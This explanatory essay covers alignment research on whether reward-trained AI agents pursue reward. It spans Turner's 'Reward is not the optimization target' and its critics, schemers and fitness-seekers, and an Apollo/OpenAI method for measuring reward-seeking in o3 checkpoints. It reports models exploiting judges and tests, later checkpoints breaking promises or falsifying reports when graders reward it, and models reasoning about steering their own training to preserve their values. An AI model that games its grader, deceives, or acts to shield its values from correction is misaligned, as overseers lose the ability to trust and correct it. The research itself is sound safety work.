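| GRPO with checkable answers | The finished answer beats its group | Shared weights change untried answers |
| GRPO with a judge | A judge prefers the finished answer | The score is itself a learned evaluation |
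| PPO with a value model | The predicted score rises | A forecast replaces part of the outcome |
| Training on edited attempts | The edited attempt succeeds | New variants arise by design |
| Distillation | The teacher would have chosen it | No outcome is involved |

Judges should rank below tests because a policy can learn to exploit them. Reflection at first rewarded its model Beam for expressing the right degree of confidence, but Beam learned to exploit how the judge inferred confidence from wording. The company therefore went back to using three simple outcomes.

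Even the first row is less like natural selection than it looks from the algebra. A reasoning model may consider several approaches, check its arithmetic and discard a bad idea before it settles on an answer. GRPO scores only the result, so the variants it selects among, unlike mutations, have already passed through the model's own evaluation.

Reflection has described its training recipe in detail, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have not published full recipes for their leading models, so how much of each method goes into the strongest models is not public. The direct tests of the Price equation used only models with 2 billion parameters or fewer. OpenAI reported in 2026 that reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios could make a model more truthful and easier to correct, but it left out the details of its training environments and data, so Samyani and Jozdien (2026) had to build their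 own for *Beneficial Trait RL*. They reproduced the main results with GRPO on OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B but got much weaker results on other models, and they suspect this was partly due to the quality of their substitute data.

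## What agents that foresee consequences are shaped to pursue

Reinforcement learning makes rewarded behaviour more common, but the same behaviour can serve different aims. A coding model that passes all its tests may be aiming to write code that works, to pass tests, or to get a high score from the program that grades its answers. Which aim it has would matter little if it acted purely on habit. But if it works out the likely consequences of its answers, its aim will affect what it does when these aims conflict, for example when it notices that a test is wrong and only a wrong answer will pass. Researchers disagree about which aims training tends to produce, and especially about whether agents trained by reward come to pursue reward itself.

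### Reward as a cause and reward as a goal

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in the essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reward changes an agent but need not be something the agent wants. Turner's example is an AI that learns to put away trash while a person presses a button to deliver each reward. The AI's network is processing trash and trash cans as it works, so the reward strengthens the computations that recognise trash, reach for it and drop it in the can. If the AI then found out what the button does, pressing it would train the AI to press it more often. But no past reward has strengthened an interest in the button, so Turner sees no reason why the AI would press it.

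The essay defines a *reward optimizer* as an agent that reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward, whether or not it represents reward internally.

Textbook theorems show that some learning algorithms converge to the policy with the highest return, but they don't contradict Turner, because they assume that the agent keeps trying every action in every state. Suppose a drug with a reward of 1,000 is 500 steps away, on the other side of the world. With a discount factor of 0.99, that reward is worth about 6.6 at the agent's present position, so an agent with correct values would pass up a single nearby reward of 1 to get the drug. An agent that has never tried the drug has no such value to act on, and it couldn't satisfy the theorems' assumption in the real world, because trying everything would soon kill it.

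Turner also rejects the objection that training, by selecting agents for high reward, should produce agents that want reward. Turner replies that evolution selected humans for inclusive genetic fitness, roughly the number of gene copies they pass on directly and through relatives, but humans do not plan their lives around it. Selecting for reward also selects equally strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the reward comes only at a goal, and the goal is the only red object, an agent that seeks red objects will score just as well as one that seeks reward.

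In the comments, Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, questioned the point about untried actions. He thought incomplete exploration would plausibly lead an agent to learn task completion instead of reward only if the two matched perfectly in practice, which he called an extremely strong condition. Another reader gave the example of a model trained on human ratings, which can almost always do slightly better by working out what the rater will like. Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain as a reinforcement learner that plans, replied that other features of the training algorithm can favour a policy even if it earns slightly less reward.

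Turner has since narrowed the claim, noting in 2023 that the essay addresses model-free policy gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO. The essay also argued that an untrained agent would be no more likely to think "this will bring reward" than "this will turn the wall blue", so training would have no thoughts about reward to strengthen. In 2025 Turner added that this argument had overlooked the pretraining of language models. A model pretrained on text about reinforcement learning can think about reward as soon as its own reinforcement learning begins, and Turner now accepts that training on human feedback may well reinforce such thoughts. In effect, pretraining supplies thoughts about reward as a variant that selection can then act on.

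### Planners and their learned values

The writer Gwern Branwen objected that Turner's argument misses the agents that matter most. A planner can choose an action that nothing has reinforced, because it compares predicted results. Gwern added that the training method makes no difference. If an evolutionary algorithm had tuned AlphaZero's network, the program would still search the game tree for wins.

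Byrnes argued that planners usually evaluate the futures they imagine with a learned value function rather than the reward function, so their plans maximise learned value. He was answering a reader who had said that reward is the target of any agent that plans with a reward function. He gave the example of an AI with a half-formed idea for a new kind of microscope. He could not imagine how anyone would write a reward function to score such an idea, but a learned value function could easily score it. Learned values might approach the true return with enough experience, but Byrnes does not expect this in a world that keeps changing, is too large to explore and contains irreversible actions.

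AlphaZero is a good test of these views because its search uses both kinds of score, the network's value for most imagined positions and the real result where a line of play reaches the end of the game. Suppose the program can capture a bishop or make a quiet move. The network values the position after the capture at 0.6 and the one after the quiet move at 0.2, but the capture lets the opponent force checkmate a few moves later. If the search stops before finding the checkmate, the program takes the bishop. If ten simulations return 0.6 before the search finds the checkmate, four more that return −1 lower the capture's average to 0.14, and the quiet move becomes the better choice.

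Gwern argues that a longer search would eventually cover the whole game and replace every estimate with a real result, so the network is only a store of shortcuts. This is true of an unlimited search, but no practical search comes close to covering the whole of chess. AlphaZero searches 80,000 positions a second, or 4.8 million a minute. With about 30 legal moves in each position, there are about 24 million ways to play just the next five moves, counting each player's moves separately. Turner therefore denies that the program as a whole optimises reward, since most of its strength comes from learned evaluations that might track something else, such as capturing pieces.

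Gwern's best evidence against that suggestion is that Go programs using tree search, when ahead, often give up territory to make the win safer. If one move wins by half a point with a probability of 0.95 and another wins by 20 points with a probability of 0.9, their expected rewards are 0.9 and 0.8, counting a win as 1 and a loss as −1. A program that pursues wins therefore takes the first move, while one that had learned to value territory would take the second. The values these programs learned evidently track the reward closely.

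Byrnes is still right about the mechanism. Suppose programmers changed AlphaZero's search so that losing counted as 1 and winning as −1, but did not retrain the network. The change would directly affect only simulations that reached the end of a game. In all others, the old network would still favour winning positions, so the program would play to win until late in the game and only then try to lose. Turner's definition does not settle this case, because AlphaZero's model contains only the rules of the game, under which the program cannot get the reward without winning.

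### AIXI and the reward button

All three positions agree about *AIXI*, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter defined mathematically in 2000. It chooses

$$a_t = \arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{o_t r_t}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\big(r_t+\cdots+r_m\big)\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The symbols $a$, $o$ and $r$ stand for actions, observations and rewards, and $m$ is the last step AIXI considers. Each $q$ is a program that, given those actions, would produce exactly those observations and rewards on a fixed computer $U$. Its length in bits is $\ell(q)$, and shorter programs count for more. No real computer can run AIXI, which weighs every program that fits its experience and picks the action that begins the plan with the highest expected total reward.

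Suppose AIXI is in the room with the trash and the button, and only two programs fit its experience so far. In a 10-bit program, reward comes from putting trash in the can, and in a 12-bit program, it comes from the button. AIXI weights them 4 to 1, which gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. With 100 steps left and ten steps for each piece of trash, tidying will bring a reward of 10. Holding down the button would bring 1 at every step if the second program is right. Pressing it once, and going back to the trash if nothing happens, has an expected reward of $0.2 \times 100 + 0.8 \times 9 = 27.2$. AIXI therefore presses the button, although it has never done so before. A REINFORCE agent that had never pressed the button would keep tidying.

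Turner accepts that AIXI would seize control of its reward, but does not think that trained systems approach AIXI as they improve. AIXI chooses its actions entirely by searching over predicted reward, which a REINFORCE agent need not do at all. Turner suggested in a footnote that the share of computation that comes from search may be the key factor, but the AlphaZero example shows that what the program searches for also matters, because a program can search extensively and still pursue a learned estimate.

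### The raspberry example

An agent that foresees consequences may also foresee how training will change it. Turner argued that an AI that cares about putting away trash and understands its own training will avoid the reward button, because pressing it would make the AI care about something else. Byrnes compared this to people who refuse to try a highly addictive drug they know they would enjoy, because they do not want to end up caring mostly about the drug.

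A reader replied with a puzzle about an agent that likes getting raspberries and realises that training will reward it highly for getting blueberries. Byrnes's reasoning implies that the agent should avoid blueberries to preserve its liking for raspberries. But *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, seems to predict that the agent will get blueberries to preserve that liking.

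Byrnes answered that the two predictions assume different kinds of learning. The 2019 paper mostly assumes model-free training that updates the agent at the end of each episode, which is rather like evolution. His own comment assumed a planner that learns continuously, for example by temporal-difference learning, as an animal does during its life.

In the evolutionary case, suppose two policies both like raspberries and start with equal shares of the population. One always picks raspberries and gets a reward of 1 per episode. The other picks blueberries during training and gets 10. If shares grow in proportion to reward, the second policy has 91 per cent after one round and 99 per cent after two. When training ends, it can go back to raspberries. An agent that foresees this has a reason to earn reward, because that is how its liking for raspberries persists. In Byrnes's human version, someone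 with an inherited wish to see lots of raspberries eaten should have many children, who will inherit the wish and eat raspberries too.

In the other case, a single agent chooses by its learned values. It values a raspberry at 1 and a blueberry at 0, and each blueberry it eats moves the blueberry value a tenth of the way towards the reward of 10. That value is 1 after one blueberry and 1.9 after two, so from then on the agent prefers blueberries. If it has 100 choices left and judges them by its present values, a future of raspberries is worth 100 and a future that begins with two blueberries is worth 0, so by those values it should avoid blueberries.

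An ordinary temporal-difference learner would not behave this way, because it makes no predictions about its own values. The agent needs a model of how it learns and the ability to choose its experiences.

The same reader saw that the main question is what a reward strengthens, which might be the thought "I should get blueberries" or the thought "I should get blueberries so that I can have raspberries later". If selection acts on whole policies, each policy does best by maximising reward. If it acts on parts of a policy, the agent should earn reward for the things it values and pass up reward for the rest. The timing of updates therefore matters less than what they act on. GRPO, for instance, scores finished answers, which resembles the evolutionary case, but it then adjusts the weights of a single network, and that adjustment may not preserve the raspberry goal. The reader suggested testing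 this by using both kinds of update, telling the agent which episodes use which, and checking whether it earns more reward when whole policies compete.

Such reasoning has since appeared in real training. In *Update-aware reasoning in an internal OpenAI model*, OpenAI reports that a model sometimes considered during reinforcement learning how its actions might shape future models. In some cases it avoided behaviour that training could reinforce, as in the second version of the raspberry example. In others it considered what training might reinforce and went ahead anyway, or asked for its output to be left out of training. In October 2026 Apollo Research reported a similar finding about another model, GLM-5.3. These examples show that a language model can produce the reasoning that Byrnes described, but not how often that reasoning determines what the model does or which values the model would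 be protecting.

### The behavioral selection model

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, start from the selection view and ask which motivations selection favours. They call any computation that influences an AI's actions a *cognitive pattern*. A pattern gains influence if the behaviour it causes leads training to strengthen it. A *motivation* is a pattern that favours actions expected to bring about a particular result. This definition is meant for predicting behaviour and does not imply that the network contains a separate part for each motivation.

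One can estimate how fit a motivation is by tracing its effects through a causal diagram. In one example, a coding model's reward is the number of tests passed plus a score from a reward model. Reward leads to selection, selection gives the motivation influence after the AI is deployed, and that influence can serve long-term goals. Suppose a model is motivated to get a high reward figure in the log files. If it can edit the files, it can raise the figure without making the motivation fitter, because training uses the reward itself and ignores the log. If it cannot edit them, it has to earn the reward, and training strengthens the motivation. A motivation's fitness can therefore depend on what the model can do.

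Three kinds of motivation are maximally fit in this diagram. *Fitness-seekers* want selection itself or one of its close causes, such as reward. *Schemers* want something that selection makes possible, such as power to pursue a long-term goal, so they behave well in training to get it. *Kludges* are collections of narrower motivations that together produce the behaviour with the highest reward. All three can behave identically in training, so the table compares them in other situations. In the third column's experiment, developers credibly offer the AI a high reward for doing something harmful.

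| Motivation | What it pursues | Response to the offer | Likely behaviour after deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeker | Reward | Accepts | Follows whatever is rewarded locally |
| Influence-seeker | Its own selection | Refuses, to avoid being trained away | Follows local selection pressures |
| Schemer | A long-term goal | Refuses, for the same reason | Tries to gain lasting power |
| Kludge | Many narrow things | Depends on its parts | Depends on its parts, perhaps much as in training |

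Reward-seekers and influence-seekers are both fitness-seekers. Mallen and Shlegeris think fitness-seekers are easier to control than schemers in one respect, because developers can influence what is rewarded, but they do not consider fitness-seekers safe.

Kludges are closest to Turner's picture of an agent with many learned habits and interests. Mallen and Shlegeris argue that kludges become less likely when training keeps producing new situations. A narrow habit doesn't help with a task it doesn't fit, but a model that tries to predict what will be rewarded often succeeds, so each new task strengthens the more general motivation. But if developers use only a few kinds of reward, a few narrow motivations may be enough.

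The motivations developers intend are usually less than maximally fit, because real rewards have flaws. For example, a model motivated only to write correct code will fail an incorrect test that a reward-seeker passes. Fitness is one of two factors in Mallen and Shlegeris's model. The other is how likely each motivation was to begin with, which they compare to the prior probability in Bayesian updating.

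Suppose a tenth of a model's behaviour comes from reward-seeking and the rest from the intended motivation, and that reward-seeking earns 5 per cent more reward. If the shares follow the discrete replicator equation, reward-seeking accounts for 23 per cent of behaviour after 20 rounds, 56 per cent after 50 and nearly all of it after 200. If training stops early, the model still mostly reflects its pretraining. Mallen and Shlegeris think many current models are in this position, finishing training without some kinds of cheating that would have been rewarded, because they never tried them.

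Other considerations also affect the starting odds. A single general aim may be simpler for a network to store than a long list of narrow ones, which favours fitness-seekers and schemers. There are far more possible long-term goals than ways to want reward, which favours schemers. But a schemer has to work out each time why earning reward serves its goal, and training may favour a model that skips that step. None of these arguments yields a number, so the analysis provides a list of candidates and reasons more than a forecast. Developers also test a model before release and retrain it if they dislike the results, which selects against reward-seeking that they can detect.

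Mallen later wrote that the original account left out the effect of reflection and deliberation, which might be the main cause of AI motivations. Much of what people want comes from their culture and cannot be explained by selection among their ancestors. Mallen expects something similar in AI systems once they can remember, communicate and stay coherent for long enough. Leaving out reflection is a large omission for agents that foresee consequences, because an agent that can examine its aims might change them without selection on outcomes causing the change.

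### Changing a model's beliefs about its grader

The candidates behave alike in training, so researchers need situations in which they behave differently. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) describe a method that Apollo Research and OpenAI developed for this. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its *grader* (whatever automated process scores its answers) and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. This definition is narrower than Turner's in one respect, because it excludes agents that collect reward without representing the grader.

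One obvious way to test whether a model favours the grader's preference over the user's is to put the grader's preference in the prompt. In one such test, a user asked a version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 for a random odd number, while stray data in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4. But models often recognise these set-ups as tests. One model chose the users' preference over the grader's and said it did so because graders would reward that choice.

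The researchers therefore changed what the model believed before the test began:

1. They generated articles, memos and manuals about a fictional world in which the grader prefers one coding style and another authority prefers the opposite.
2. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies ordinary coding tasks and compared how often each used the style.

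The documents described only what each authority wanted. They left out how AI models behaved so that the model could not simply imitate a description. According to the full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, each copy trained on roughly 9,200 documents, or 20 million tokens.

The second authority addresses a problem in early trials. A model that learns its grader likes a certain style may conclude that users like it too, and adopt it for their sake. If the documents say that users want the opposite, concern for users no longer explains why the model adopts the style.

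The measure is the difference between the two copies in log-odds:

$$\Delta_f = \mathrm{logit}\,R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \mathrm{logit}\,R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

Here $R(G_f, D_{\neg f})$ is how often the model uses style $f$ when it has learned that the grader $G$ prefers $f$ and the other authority $D$ prefers the alternative. The logit of a rate $R$ is $\ln\frac{R}{1-R}$. If the two copies use the style 80 and 40 per cent of the time, the difference in logits is $1.39 - (-0.41) = 1.79$. A positive result means that the model follows the grader's preference over the other authority's.

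To check the method, the researchers trained three copies of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, each to please a different authority (the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership). On short Python tasks, the method identified the right authority each time. On the other three groups of tasks, the copy trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader when the two conflicted. The researchers attribute this to the copy's training, because the original model already leaned towards the grader and this copy had learned its role least well. That is plausible, but it means the sign of a single result is not a reliable guide to what a model is aiming at. Changes between versions of the same model are better evidence, and the copy trained to please users had moved towards users.

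The method also identified models that cheat. Redwood Research had separately trained a version of gpt-oss-120b to exploit flaws in its tests. On one coding style, the average difference in the grader's favour was 33 percentage points for the original and 86 for the cheating version. For Kimi K2.5, another open model, the corresponding figures were 2 and 15.

### Four checkpoints of o3

The main experiment used four checkpoints, or saved versions, from one reinforcement learning run that trained o3's abilities without safety training. The three style choices were matters of taste: list comprehensions or for-loops, single or double quotation marks, and catching errors or stopping at the first one. The four authorities were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. The experiment trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of six pairs of authorities,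 three styles and two directions, or 144 copies in all.

On average across 14 groups of coding tasks, the model sided with the grader more strongly at the late checkpoint than at the early one, whichever authority the grader conflicted with. The model's choices between the other authorities changed comparatively little, so later training had not simply made it more responsive to any authority in the documents. The increase was clear on short Python tasks and on a task about broken promises, but smaller and mixed on two other groups that the researchers examined closely.

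They also tested honesty, which matters more than quotation marks. In the task about promises, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and later needs the tool to finish the job. One set of documents said that the grader rewards finishing tasks by any means and that OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other set swapped the grader and the leadership. The table shows how often the model broke its promise, in about 300 attempts per condition.

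| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 2 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 68 |

In a second task, the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies reports to a regulator. The difference was again small early and large late.

The 87 per cent is close to the late checkpoint's rate of promise-breaking before it saw any documents. Learning that the grader rewards finished tasks therefore changed little, perhaps because the model already acted as if this were true. The documents that said the grader rewards honesty caused the large change. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking, probably because both draw attention to honesty. Comparing the two sets is therefore more informative than looking at either figure alone.

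These results count against a broad reading of Turner's essay. In the honesty condition, the late checkpoint usually kept its promise and gave up the task, although, according to its documents, OpenAI's leadership wanted the task done. This behavior is close to Turner's description of a reward optimizer, which prefers reward without task completion. But o3 is a pretrained language model, the case that Turner had conceded might be different in 2025.

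The results cannot show why the model cares about the grader. Højmark and colleagues say that their definition does not distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that wants it to avoid modification or gain influence. In Mallen and Shlegeris's terms, the late checkpoint could be a reward-seeker, a schemer, or a kludge that includes a habit of meeting the grader's standards in coding tasks. More innocently, the model might treat the grader as the best guide to what OpenAI really wants, since companies do not always reward what their leaders say they want. The documents make this less likely but do not rule it out.

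One of these possibilities is harder to judge because the model's written reasoning is not a full record. In a separate set of tests, the early and late checkpoints mentioned the grader in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts but took actions aimed at it in 39 to 42 per cent, so they sometimes took such actions without mentioning the grader. The contrastive method does not depend on what the model writes, but it cannot identify a motive from the model's behaviour.

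Training may not have caused all of the increase. Later checkpoints might absorb documents better, or reason for longer and so recall them more often. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* examines these explanations and finds that none accounts for the results. Still, the four checkpoints come from a single run, and on some tasks the models seldom recalled the documents' content. The checkpoints also had no safety training, so the figures do not describe the o3 that OpenAI released.

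### The attempt to reproduce the effect on Olmo 3

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tested whether the effect generalises to another model, Olmo 3. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the answers. The study, which began as a course project and appeared on 4 December 2026, did not reproduce the effect.

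This result counts against the idea that reinforcement learning always makes a language model more responsive to its grader. It is much weaker evidence about o3, because the two models differ in size, pretraining, and how much and how varied their reinforcement learning was. If Mallen and Shlegeris are right that varied training favours general motivations, a shorter or narrower run should produce less reward-seeking. The effect may also be missing because the documents did not change the model's beliefs enough to affect its code. The result also does not show that Olmo 3 has the motives its developers intended, since a model driven by a kludge of narrow habits would also be unaffected by what it had read about graders.

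Reinforcement learning did change another aspect of how Olmo models respond to tests. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3* compares two 32-billion-parameter versions that differ only by about three extra weeks of RLVR. The later version said roughly twice as often that it might be in an evaluation. Across training as a whole, such remarks were rare in pretraining, became much more common when the model learned from example answers, collapsed when it learned from pairs of better and worse answers, and rose again with RLVR. This does not contradict vigji's result, because a model can recognize a test without pursuing a high score. But it makes it less likely that RLVR was too weak to affect how Olmo models reason about evaluation, although the two studies may not have used the same checkpoints.

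Outsiders cannot repeat the o3 experiment because OpenAI has not released the checkpoints, but they can check the Olmo experiment because vigji published the code, documents, trained additions to the model and every test output.
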